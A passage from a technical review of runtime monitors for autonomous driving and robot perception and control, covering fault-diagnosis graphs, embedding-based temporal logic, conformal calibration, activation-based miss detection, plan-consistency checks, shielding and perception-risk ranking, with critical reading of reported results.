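| Deterministic | 93.69% | 83.18% |
| Reliability ranking | 94.65% | 85.61% |
| Report everything in scope | 89.09% | 72.12% |

The factor graph was best at identifying failed outputs, but the reliability ranking was best at identifying failed modules. The ranking depends on putting the modules in the right order, and that order could change with the weather or a software update.

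The output scores look high partly because most failure modes are absent most of the time. The factor graph had a precision of 85.22% (the share of reported faults that were real) and a recall of 67.12% (the share of real faults that it reported). Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it found 98 of 146 output faults and reported 17 false ones, among 1,980 statuses. A monitor that never reported a fault would have been right on 92.6% of the statuses. The deterministic algorithm was only slightly more accurate than that, and the rule that reports everything in scope was less accurate.

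For detection alone, simple methods worked about as well as the factor graph. Treating any failed test as evidence of a fault gave the right answer in 89.09% of samples. The factor graph scored 88.48% when judged by the outputs and 64.85% when judged by the modules, because it sometimes explained a failed test as a false alarm. An engineer could therefore use the simple rule to detect a fault and the factor graph to find its cause.

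Linking two consecutive graphs raised the factor graph's accuracy only slightly, to 96.88% for outputs and 83.74% for modules. Results varied greatly between scenes. With the linked graphs, the factor graph found every output fault when a car cut in from the left, but only 34% of output faults in the scene with traffic cones. In the turkey scene, the tests themselves had a recall of only 38%.

The scores probably overstate how well the algorithms would do in unfamiliar situations. The researchers sampled a limited number of simulated drives every 0.3 seconds, then randomly split the 1,650 samples into training, validation and test sets. A test sample could therefore be almost identical to a training sample. Splitting by whole drives or by type of scene would have been a stricter test.

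Speed is less of a concern. The factor graph took 0.79 milliseconds on average for a single graph and 2.53 milliseconds for two linked graphs. These times cover only the identification step.

### A deer that two sensors missed

The researchers did test one new scene, a deer crossing the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera missed it, so the check comparing their outputs failed, and the factor graph correctly identified the camera's error. The first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 m/s and needed only 1.4 seconds to stop.

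The alarm then stopped briefly as the car got closer. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but the lidar missed it too. The camera and lidar outputs now matched, with no deer in either, and the radar had no conflicting detection. The alarm returned when the deer came back into the radar's view. A car that cancelled its braking as soon as the alarm stopped could have sped up again towards the deer.

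Antonante and colleagues suggest that the monitor could infer that an object probably still exists after it leaves one sensor's view. In ten runs of this scene under different light and weather, the factor graph raised no false alarms, and the average warning time was 7.54 seconds.

### A temporal formula as one test

A diagnostic graph can use a temporal formula as one of its tests. Antonante and colleagues give the example of a TQTL rule that an object confidently detected as a cyclist must still be detected as one for the next five frames. The test covers several consecutive graphs and fails if the formula is false. The graph then combines this result with those of its other tests.

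Suppose a camera-based detector labels an object "cyclist" in two frames and "pedestrian" in the next, while a lidar-based detector labels it "cyclist" in all three. The rule that an object must keep its class fails for the camera between the second and third frames, but this failure alone does not show which label is wrong. The rule that the camera and lidar labels must match passes in the first two frames and fails in the third. A wrong camera label in the third frame is a single fault that explains both failures.

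The engineer has to list the right faults in each test's scope. For a rule that relies on identifiers, these include tracking errors. If the graph has no failure mode for the tracker, the algorithm will attribute tracking errors to a detector.

False alarms also affect the algorithms differently. If the cyclist gets off the bicycle and both detectors correctly change the label to "pedestrian", the class rule fails for both, while every comparison between them passes. The deterministic algorithm has to report a fault because it assumes that a test fails only when there is one. The probabilistic algorithm can treat both failures as false alarms if it has learned that the rule sometimes fails on correct outputs.

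Turning a formula into a test loses some information because the graph uses only whether the test passed or failed, not the robustness value. Antonante and colleagues suggest that tests could also return a severity. The failure modes in the Apollo experiment, such as "the camera's output misses an obstacle", don't identify individual objects, so the car would still need the details of the failed test to know where to look.

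### Later approaches

*Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simpler method, implemented on automated shuttles. Its graph records which components depend on which. When a component reports an error, the system marks everything that depends on it as "ignore", so that one broken sensor doesn't appear as separate faults in localisation and perception. In one scenario, though, the localisation group briefly showed its own error first because one of its checks reacted faster.

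This method suits faults that spread in a known direction, such as missing lidar data. It doesn't identify which sensor is wrong when two disagree and both are delivering data on time. Ignoring dependent components could also hide a separate fault in one of them.

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) also combines tests, but adds a causal model that relates each test result to possible faults, the robot's state and its environment. It uses counterfactual reasoning to examine how the results would differ under other hypotheses about the fault. For example, darkness can make a robot that locates itself by camera lose track of its surroundings. Including the environment could help with shared errors, because the model could represent fog as a single cause that affects both the camera and the lidar.

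*The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model* (2025) extends the original theory for processors by studying networks in which every working unit has at least g working neighbours. This condition rules out the worst combinations of faults, which can increase the number of faults that the tests are guaranteed to identify. For a car, an engineer would need evidence that such combinations are impossible, which is hard to get because weather can affect several sensors at once.

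*A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) cites work that drops a different assumption, that a working unit always tests others correctly. That is closer to the situation in a car, where two working sensors can disagree.

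## Formulas evaluated on learned image features

A formula over an object list can refer only to what the list contains, such as classes, boxes and positions. A robot arm often needs to meet other kinds of requirement, for example that once the gripper holds a cup, it keeps holding it until the cup is over the tray:

always (holding implies (holding until over the tray))

The temporal part of the formula is simple, but bounding boxes have no "holding" attribute, so an engineer has to add a detector for it, and that detector can be wrong.

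In *SkillWrapper*, Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025) used the general-purpose model GPT-5 to judge such conditions from images of a robot arm. It judged "holding" correctly in only 60% of the images, although it was always right about whether a mug was full or a plate dirty. The errors all involved one sponge, possibly because its colour was too similar to the background. The open model Qwen3-VL judged "holding" correctly in four of five images. These samples are small, but a single wrong "not holding" violates the formula, so a monitor that relied on GPT-5 would raise false alarms whenever the robot picked up the sponge.

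### Embeddings and reference images

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called the encoder, computes from an image. Encoders trained on large image collections tend to produce similar embeddings for similar scenes, so the distance between two embeddings roughly measures how alike the scenes are. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* compares eight views of a simulated home by the distances between their embeddings. The embeddings for views of the fireplace and seating area were close to each other, as were those for views of the dining area, and the distances between the two groups were larger.

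*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) builds a logic on these distances, called Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL). An engineer defines "holding" by supplying reference images in which the gripper holds the object. The monitor embeds the current image and measures its distance to each reference. The condition is true if the smallest distance is at most a threshold. The rest of the formula uses the ordinary temporal operators.

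In the worked example, the reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, and the formula requires the object to stay ungrasped. Each frame's robustness is the threshold of 0.409 minus the distance.

| Frame | Distance to the nearest reference | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 |

"Always" takes the smallest value, −0.018, so the trace violates the formula. (The paper prints −0.019, probably because of rounding.) The violation occurs in frame 15, where the gripper has grasped the object.

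The distance rises by only 0.024 at the grasp, between the last two frames. This is less than in either earlier step, so the verdict depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.40 the monitor would have reported the grasp one frame earlier, and at 0.43 it would have missed it. The robustness of −0.018 also doesn't correspond to a physical quantity, unlike a robustness in metres.

### Agreement with the true state

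Kapoor and colleagues first tested ETL on a simulated car driving around a small area, with its exact position available from the simulator. They used 40 of 100 drives to set thresholds and the rest for testing. For the condition "the car is at goal A", the monitor was correct in 98.6% of frames. But its precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.83 imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that always output "no" would have been correct in about 95%.

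The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, is more informative here. It was 0.85 for the goal and 0.80 for a zone around an obstacle. For the obstacle zone, almost a third of the monitor's positive results were wrong. In every test drive, the monitor correctly determined whether the car reached one goal and then another.

The next tests used simulated robot arms that stack blocks, sort them by colour, or pick up an object and place it beyond a wall. Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two monitors that measure how far an image departs from those of successful runs. PCA-kmeans groups the successful embeddings into clusters and measures the distance to the nearest one, while logpZO learns which embeddings are common. The F1 scores were:

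| Task | ETL | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.897 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting | 0.593 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

ETL's average lead over logpZO is small. Its clearer advantage is that an engineer can write a formula about a particular event or order of events, whereas the other two methods only measure how unusual an image is.

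On five recordings of real robots from the DROID dataset, ETL had a mean F1 score of 0.813 and identified the order of the task's phases correctly in four. Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, scored 0.390 and got the order right in two, but it is a weak baseline because it is a small model from 2024.

Another DROID test shows that a monitor can score well on order even when one of its conditions is useless. Kapoor and colleagues evaluated the monitor on 15 of 25 recordings in which a robot grasps an object and then releases it. The monitor identified the order correctly in all 15. But the "release" condition had a recall of 1.000, a precision of 0.162 and an agreement of 0.163, which imply that it was true in practically every frame. A formula that requires a hold and then a release would therefore be satisfied almost as soon as the monitor detected a hold. Replacing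 "release" with "true" would hardly change the result, so the formula is close to vacuous.

This happens because an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. A single image isn't enough to tell them apart, but the engineer could define a condition for "gripper open" and write a formula that requires it to become true after "holding". The paper's ground truth works this way, using the gripper's position sensor.

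### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

The F1 comparisons use the thresholds that gave the best F1 score on labelled data. Kapoor and colleagues also use conformal prediction to set a threshold with a statistical guarantee.

The engineer chooses an acceptable error rate and collects examples that played no part in training. Each example gets a score, and the threshold is the k-th smallest of the n scores, where

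k = (1 − error rate) × (n + 1), rounded up

With 99 examples and an error rate of 5%, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. Suppose a new example is added and all 100 are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It can exceed the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of at most 5%. This bound doesn't depend on the distribution of the scores or the quality of the encoder.

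For ETL, an example is a whole demonstration of a task. To calibrate "holding" on each demonstration, the engineer records the largest distance among the frames in which the gripper holds the object, which is the distance for the frame that is hardest to recognise. If the threshold is the 95th smallest of 99 such distances, the monitor has at least a 95% chance of recognising every holding frame in a new demonstration.

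In the car experiment, with an error rate of 10%, this method raised recall for goal A from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. It made little difference for the obstacle zone because the F1 threshold was already generous.

The guarantee limits only how often the monitor misses a condition that is true. It doesn't limit how often the monitor reports a condition as true when it is false, so an enormous threshold would trivially satisfy it. Whether a generous threshold errs on the safe side depends on the formula. For "never be near fire", it causes false alarms but few misses, but for "always hold the cup", the monitor may still report "holding" after the robot has dropped the cup. An engineer worried about drops should instead calibrate a condition for the dropped state.

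Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out two further limits. First, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. By their formula, the true error rate varies between sets of 99 examples with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and they suggest using around 1,000 examples. Second, the errors can all fall in one group. If 5% of the cups are glass, a monitor could fail on every glass cup and still meet the guarantee. Calibrating each group separately solves this, but at a 5% error rate each group needs at least 19 examples, because with fewer the threshold would have to exceed the largest calibration score.

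### Why frames of one video are not separate examples

The ranking argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, which *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) defines as every ordering being equally likely. Frames from one video don't meet this condition because each frame closely resembles the one before it, so the original order is more likely than a random shuffle.

At 25 frames per second, 99 frames cover about four seconds, and they might all show the same cup in the same light from the same angle. The 95th smallest distance would then describe that one pick-up well, but we could infer very little from it about the next cup.

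*CHAMP* (2024), which estimates human poses from video, notes that exchangeability typically fails when the calibration set is a single video, so it uses sequences from different videos. ETL similarly takes one score from each demonstration. Frames within a demonstration may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the demonstrations are exchangeable. *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) makes the same assumption for predicted trajectories and warns against calibrating on the model's training data, since the model's errors on that data aren't representative.

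Sometimes a robot has only one recording to learn from. Lee and Matni (2024) show in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* that calibration can still work approximately if moments far apart in time are nearly independent. The guaranteed error rate then includes an extra term that depends on how strongly the data are correlated. They believe this term is unavoidable without strong assumptions about the data.

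### Predicting robustness from images

ETL avoids physical quantities such as distance and speed. A monitor can instead estimate them, or the robustness of a formula about them, directly from images. The simplest approach is to train a network to predict the robustness of one formula, but the network needs retraining if the engineer changes "the last 4 steps" to "the last 8 steps".

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict a set of temporal building blocks. Each block applies "always" or "at some time" to one basic condition over a fixed number of past steps. The experiments use seven conditions, such as having enough clearance ahead, and five time windows, which gives 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 blocks. An engineer can join blocks with "and" and "or" into new formulas without retraining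 the network. The monitor computes the result by taking minimums and maximums of the predicted values.

Taking a minimum or maximum never enlarges the error. If every block's prediction is too high by at most 0.5, the formula's value is also too high by at most 0.5. Conformal calibration can therefore find an error margin for the blocks that also covers every formula made from them. The monitor subtracts this margin from its prediction to get a lower bound. If the predicted robustness is 1.0 and the margin is 0.56, the bound is 0.44 and the monitor certifies the condition as satisfied. With a margin of 2.25, the bound would be −1.25 and the verdict would be "uncertain".

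Hoxha and colleagues also built a version that predicts only the seven current values and stores them as the robot moves. This version is easier to learn and works for any formula over the seven conditions within the stored history. But for "always over the last 16 steps", the margin has to cover the worst error in 17 predictions, so it tends to grow with the window.

### Results at a crossroad and on Waymo data

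The first test used a simulated robot that crosses paths with three pedestrians. The monitor received small overhead images with added fog, noise and compression. Hoxha and colleagues used 5,000 episodes for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing.

The second test used real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, but the monitor's inputs were bird's-eye images that the researchers rendered from the data. The test therefore leaves out most of the difficulty of recognising a pedestrian in a photograph.

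The table gives the error margins at an error rate of 10% for the formula "the space ahead has always been clear". A smaller margin lets the monitor certify more moments as safe.

| Past steps covered | Crossroad, building blocks | Crossroad, current values | Waymo, building blocks | Waymo, current values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 2.25 | 1.91 | 2.94 |

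At the crossroad, the monitor that predicts current values works better than the building-block monitor for the shortest window and much worse for the longest. With 16 steps, it certified 60.0% of moments as safe and the building-block monitor certified 87.4%, when practically all were safe. On the Waymo data, the building-block monitor had the smaller margin throughout.

These margins are specific to the formula, but the monitor can recalculate the margin for a new formula from stored errors without collecting new data. A single margin for all 70 blocks would be at least as large.

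These margins also rest on a fairly weak guarantee, that the bound is correct with 90% probability at one randomly chosen moment in an episode. Under a stricter guarantee, that the bound is correct throughout the episode, the margins for 16 steps rise to 5.61 for building blocks and 6.67 for current values at the crossroad. On the Waymo data they rise to 8.78 and 4.27, so the ranking there reverses. The paper says predicting current values is better on both datasets under this guarantee, but its reported margins support that only for Waymo.

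A monitor with a 90% guarantee can also miss many unsafe moments. One of the safety-critical Waymo formulas was true 96% of the time. The building-block monitor certified 85.0% of moments as safe and was correct for 98.5% of these, but it wrongly certified 31.9% of all the unsafe moments. The guarantee allows this because only 4% of moments were unsafe, which is less than the 10% error rate it permits. The version that predicts current values certified fewer moments as safe, 71.9%, and wrongly certified 10.4% of the unsafe ones.

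### TRIM: monitoring a detector without a formula

TRIM, the formula-free lidar monitor from Yatbaz and colleagues, takes as input a detector's activations, the numbers that its hidden layers compute. The best version of TRIM summarises each of the 384 channels in two early layers with five statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. This gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network uses the summaries from four frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, to output the probability that the detector has missed a road user.

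The network learned from 22,507 labelled frames, 3,040 of which contained a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues measured how often it scores a frame with a miss higher than a frame without one, which would be 50% by chance. The version that uses only one frame reached 68.6%, and the version that uses four reached 70.4%. When both were set to catch 95% of the frames with misses, the one-frame version also flagged 82% of the frames without misses, and the four-frame version flagged 76%.

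Observing the detector over time therefore helps slightly. A version of the monitor trained to predict misses 1.5 seconds ahead did almost as well as one trained on the current frame. This may mean the activations contain early signs of failure, though Yatbaz and colleagues note that persistent errors could also contribute.

An ETL or building-block alarm refers to a condition that an engineer wrote down, whereas a TRIM alarm means only that the activations resemble those from earlier misses. A TRIM alarm doesn't identify the missed object or its position, so the car couldn't use it to brake for a particular pedestrian. But TRIM doesn't require anyone to foresee what form the error will take.

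### Errors these monitors could add to the object checks

Checks on the object list miss consistent errors, but monitors that read the images or activations used to produce the list could detect some of them.

| Monitor | Error it could expose | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ETL | The robot drops a cup while every reported box stays plausible | States that look alike, such as an open gripper before and after a task |
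| Building blocks | The object list is empty but the image suggests too little clearance | A pedestrian that the monitor's own network also misses |
| TRIM | The detector never reports a road user | Many false alarms, and no location |

Of the three, only TRIM has been tested on a real detector's misses. A distant pedestrian would be a hard case for ETL, because a few pixels probably change the embedding of a whole street scene very little. The building-block monitor would need another rule to compare its clearance estimate with the object list.

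### Learned conditions in unfamiliar scenes

An encoder computes an embedding for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data. ETL has no separate verdict for unfamiliar images, so the monitor still returns "true" or "false".

If the new image lies far from every reference, the result depends on how the engineer wrote the formula. The image violates "always resemble one of these safe scenes", so the monitor raises an alarm, perhaps a false one. But it also satisfies "never resemble one of these fires", so a monitor using that formula raises no alarm, even if the image shows a kind of fire that the references don't include. The first formula is safer but could be unusable for a robot that often enters new rooms. An unfamiliar image may also lie close to the wrong reference.

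Small changes to a scene can cause errors. When Yang and colleagues replaced the objects in their scenes, GPT-5's accuracy in judging whether an object was on a plate fell to 73.3%. They suggest that the model can mistake a small plate for a saucer. In heavy shadow, GPT-5's accuracy in judging whether a two-armed robot's right gripper was empty fell from 100% to 80%.

Conformal calibration doesn't protect against this, because its guarantee covers only examples like those in the calibration set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A threshold calibrated on daytime images would have no guarantee at night. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows coverage falling far below a 90% target for a long stretch when the data drift, and proposes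 a modified method that stays close to the target.

An engineer could add a separate check that reports "unknown" when an image is too far from all the references and calibration images, much as PCA-kmeans measures distance from successful runs. The robot would then need a safe response to "unknown", such as stopping its arm.

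## Monitoring what a learned controller does

A controller determines how a car or robot moves. A learned controller, which researchers call a policy, uses a neural network to do this. Some networks learn by trial and error from a reward (reinforcement learning), while others learn to copy recorded demonstrations (imitation learning). A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the drawer", and outputs the movements of a robot arm.

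*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, divides policy monitors into those that check an explicit logical specification and those that rely on heuristics for what a failure looks like. Temporal logic monitors belong to the first group. When they monitor a learned controller, the trace they check records what the robot does as well as what it perceives.

### Requirements on perception and on behaviour

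"A cyclist in plain view must not vanish" is a requirement on perception. "The car always stays more than 5 m from a cyclist" is a requirement on behaviour. Either can hold without the other:

| Cyclist stays in the object stream | Car stays over 5 m away | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The detector tracks the cyclist, and the car follows at 10 m. |
| Yes | No | The detector tracks the cyclist, but the policy closes to 3 m. |
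| No | Yes | The cyclist vanishes for five frames while the car waits at a red light 20 m away. |
| No | No | The cyclist vanishes, and the policy accelerates to within 3 m. |

The second column refers to the true distance, which a monitor in the car doesn't have. In the last row, the car approaches a cyclist who is missing from the object stream, so the behaviour formula holds and only the perception rule raises an alarm.

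### How much of a perceived margin is real

Suppose the perceived distance to the cyclist is never wrong by more than e metres. The true margin, which is the true distance minus the required distance, is then at least the perceived margin minus e. At a perceived distance of 8 m and a required distance of 5 m, the perceived margin is 3 m. An error of up to 2 m leaves a true margin of at least 1 m. With an error of up to 4 m, the true margin could be as low as −1 m, so the car may already be too close.

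An engineer can account for an error of e metres in the rule by requiring a perceived distance of more than 5 + e metres. With e = 2, the monitor raises an alarm when the perceived distance is below 7 m. This causes more false alarms, because a cyclist who is 8.9 m away can appear to be 6.9 m away.

The same bound applies to the robustness of formulas built from "always", "eventually", "and" and "or", as in the building-block monitor from Hoxha and colleagues. For "always", e must cover the worst frame in the window.

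The error must also be measured in the quantity that the formula compares. For example, time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, so a perceived distance of 20 m and closing speed of 5 m/s give 4 seconds. If the distance can be off by 2 m and the speed by 1 m/s, the true value lies between 18/6 = 3 seconds and 22/4 = 5.5 seconds. If a rule requires at least 3.5 seconds, the perceived margin is 0.5 seconds but the guaranteed margin is −0.5 seconds.

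Conformal calibration can supply a value for e, but the bound then holds only with a chosen probability and in scenes like the calibration examples. It also doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no perceived distance to which e applies. For "every pedestrian is over 5 m away", the monitor takes the smallest margin over all detected pedestrians. If none are detected, the usual convention sets that value to +∞, so the monitor reports the highest possible robustness even if the car is about to hit someone.

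### Temporal logic monitors on robot arms

The largest recent experiments avoid the perception problem by reading the true state from a simulator. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, tested vision-language-action models on 200 simulated household tasks, such as retrieving an object from a crowded table. They wrote the safety rules separately from the task goals. In one group of tasks, the robot must close a jar before lifting it:

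(jar not lifted) weak until (jar closed)

The rule uses weak "until", which doesn't require the robot to ever close the jar. Under ordinary "until", a robot that did nothing would violate the rule. The monitor checks the rule at every simulation step but never intervenes.

Before Peng and colleagues trained them further on demonstrations of these tasks, three of the models violated no rule in 78% to 83% of runs but completed fewer than 2% of the tasks. In half to four fifths of the runs without a violation, the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues call these runs vacuously safe.

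| Model | Runs with a violation, before training | Runs with a violation, after training | Violations among runs with contact, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.3% | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| π0 | 16.7% | 23.8% | 24.8% |
| SmolVLA | 16.8% | 37.3% | 42.1% |

Training lowered the violation rate of all three models in runs where they touched something, from 54% to 21% for π0.5. But the models also touched objects about twice as often, and two of them had more violations overall. Each trained model still broke a rule in between 6% and 21% of the runs where it completed the task.

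Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, tested seven policies on 90 simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks. One of their rules covers drops and unstable grips:

always (object grasped implies (stable grasp until object released))

Once an "always" formula is false, it stays false, so an ordinary monitor would not count a second drop. Huang and colleagues therefore reset the monitor when the robot recovers. They divide the number of violations by the number of times a rule's trigger came true, so that a policy doesn't score worse just because it grasps more objects.

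On the simpler set of tasks, the more successful policies had fewer violations per trigger. On the harder set the trend was reversed, but it covered only five policies and was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that more capable policies are less safe. There is clearer cause for concern in the tasks of plating and serving food, where successful runs had about 0.10 violations per trigger, compared with 0.06 across all runs.

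These rates describe the policies, not the monitors. The monitor reads exact positions and contacts, and its verdict defines what counts as a violation, so it has no detection or false-alarm rate. On a real arm, it would have to estimate conditions such as "grasped" from cameras and force sensors. Huang and colleagues say that anyone deploying these monitors must measure how perception errors degrade them. The image-based conditions from Kapoor and colleagues are one possible source of these estimates, but their uneven scores on simulated arms suggest that the monitors could become much less accurate on some tasks.

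### Monitors for driving policies

The closest driving experiments with explicit rules use Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written control logic. *ProbGuard* (2025) presents a monitor that predicts violations of rules such as "no collision has occurred". The monitor warned before every violation in the test scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead in some collision scenarios. That detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a monitor that warned constantly would also detect every violation. Warnings that early may also reflect a generally risky scene more than a specific danger.

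*SENTIL* (2026) describes a temporal logic monitor for Apollo in the CARLA simulator. The monitor detected violations an average of 2.1 milliseconds after the sensor measurement, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* tests a learned monitor on four end-to-end learned planners. The planners ran on recorded drives without controlling the car, so the collisions were hypothetical. The monitor detected most collision episodes with one false-alarm event every 30 seconds. The planners entered a new episode every 26 to 45 seconds, so false alarms were about as frequent as the episodes.

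### Checking whether successive plans agree

Many policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 steps and executes 8, the second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses this overlap to detect erratic behaviour without a temporal logic formula.

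Comparing one plan with the next would cause false alarms, because a policy may have two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and choose between them at random. The monitor therefore samples many plans at each step and measures the statistical distance D between the two sets, using only the overlapping actions. It adds these distances up over the run:

score = D(plans 1, plans 2) + D(plans 2, plans 3) + …

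The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds the 95th percentile of the final scores from earlier successful runs. This conformal calibration limits false alarms to about 5% of similar successful runs.

The monitor worked well on erratic policies. When two simulated robots had to close a box together, it correctly classified 96% of runs as successes or failures. It did much worse on policies that were confident but wrong, such as one that stalls or keeps putting an object in the wrong place. In tests dominated by such failures, it caught only 44% of them. These failures are like consistent errors in perception, because each wrong plan agrees with the one before.

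Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model that watches a video of the run and compares it with a description of the task. Together, the two monitors caught 93% of these failures, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, the consistency check alone caught 8 of 10 failures, and the combination caught all 10. Both setups raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. GPT-4o, the vision-language model used in some of the tests, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is acceptable for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one about to hit something.

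A temporal formula with a deadline, such as "the box is closed within 30 seconds", can also catch a stalled robot. But the monitor needs a reliable test for "closed", and it can raise the alarm only after the deadline has passed.

Later work applies consistency checks to driving. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a check that scores how much a driving model's recent plans and controls have changed. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares a driving model's trajectory with the model's written description of the manoeuvre. This can expose mismatches, such as a trajectory that continues through a junction when the description is "yield", but it cannot detect an error that appears in both.

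### Handing over, filtering actions and stopping

One response to an alarm is to hand control to a simpler fallback controller. *Drive the Thoughts* cites monitors that do this after comparing a planner's trajectory with the predicted movements of other road users. The alarm has to come while the car is still in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe.

Suppose the fallback controller brakes at 5 m/s² and the car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The car needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If the handover takes 0.1 seconds, the car covers another metre first. If the obstacle can also be 3 m closer than it appears, the handover has to begin at a perceived distance of at least 14 m. If it begins at 13 m, the car may not stop in time. The fallback controller's input must also show that the obstacle is there.

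Shielding filters the policy's actions before the robot carries them out. Alshiekh and colleagues described it for reinforcement learning in 2018. The engineer supplies a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of how actions change the robot's surroundings. A program works out in advance the states from which the robot can always keep obeying the rule. During operation, the shield allows an action only if it leads to one of these states, and otherwise substitutes an action that does.

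If the car in the braking example has 12 m left, a shield would block "keep this speed for half a second" and brake instead, because keeping speed would leave only 7 m for a 10 m stop. The shield lets the policy's other actions through unchanged.

A shield's guarantee depends on the model and the perceived state. It fails if the brakes are weaker than in the model, if a pedestrian moves in a way the model excludes, or if the object list omits an obstacle. The robot must also start in a state from which a safe action exists.

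Stopping is the simplest response, and it gives a person time to intervene. It works only if the robot can stop in time and is safe once stopped. Both conditions often hold for an arm above a table, but less often for a car in a motorway lane or an arm holding a tilted cup of hot coffee.

### Whether acting on an alarm helps

*RESCUE* measures whether acting on an alarm is better than ignoring it. It saves the simulator's state at regular points during each run, then returns to those points to compare letting the policy continue with running a short recovery script. In the script, the arm pauses, puts down anything it is holding and draws back before the policy resumes.

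For one policy, 14 of 66 failed runs contained a saved point from which simply continuing had at least an even chance of success. Running the script raised that number to 33. But for two deliberately weakened versions of that policy, the script lowered the number, from 50 to 43 of 51 failed runs in one and from 51 to 41 of 87 in the other. For the original policy, the monitor that tracks the robot's progress also tended to raise its alarms too late. They came at step 133 of 220 on average, while the last point from which the script could help came at a median of step 64.

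The researchers also evaluated a third response, stopping and starting again, by assigning a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful run. Stopping a failing run at step 133 instead of step 220 reduces the penalty by about 0.09. A false alarm adds about 1.24, because the robot has to reset and repeat a run that would have succeeded. One false alarm therefore cancels out the benefit of almost 14 correct ones. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could raise false alarms in at most 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs before it increased the total penalty.

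This calculation counts only lost time, since every failure in the experiment was a run that exceeded its time limit. But if each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the progress monitor would be worthwhile by the same formula at any false-alarm rate below about 11%, which includes its actual rate of 7.25%.

### Ranking perception failures by their effect on the plan

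The cost of false alarms is also a reason not to respond to every perception error. A missed car is dangerous if it is about to cross the planned path, but it may not matter at all if it is parked on another street. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate this difference in four steps:

1. A fault monitor, such as a diagnostic graph, reports what has failed.
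2. A program constructs plausible alternative scenes, for example by adding a car that only the radar detected.
3. A prediction network samples how the other road users might move in the perceived scene and in the alternatives, given the car's planned path.
4. The program computes the risk to that path in each sample, for example from the time to collision.

It then compares the two sets of risks:

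relative risk = probability that the alternative risk exceeds θ, given that the perceived risk does not

The limit θ is a high percentile of the risks in the perceived scene. Almost all the samples from the alternative scenes exceed θ if the detector missed a car on a collision course, but few do if it missed a parked car far from the path. The monitor raises an alarm if the relative risk is above 0.9 with high confidence, and an engineer could set several such limits, each with its own response. A correctly detected car that cuts in raises the risk in both the perceived and alternative scenes, so it doesn't trigger an alarm about perception.

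Tests of the method used 100 simulated driving scenarios with injected faults, such as missing cars, phantom obstacles and wrong speeds. Twenty-four of the scenarios ended in a collision.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Average warning before a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 0.81 | 0.92 | 4.72 s |
| Probability of collision | 0.28 | 0.92 | 4.33 s |
| Worst-case reachability | 0.24 | 0.96 | 7.10 s |

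The worst-case method assumes both vehicles steer towards a collision, and its figures imply that it raised an alarm in 94 of the 100 scenarios. A monitor that always raised an alarm would have had the same precision. The relative-risk method raised only 5 false alarms and missed 2 collisions.

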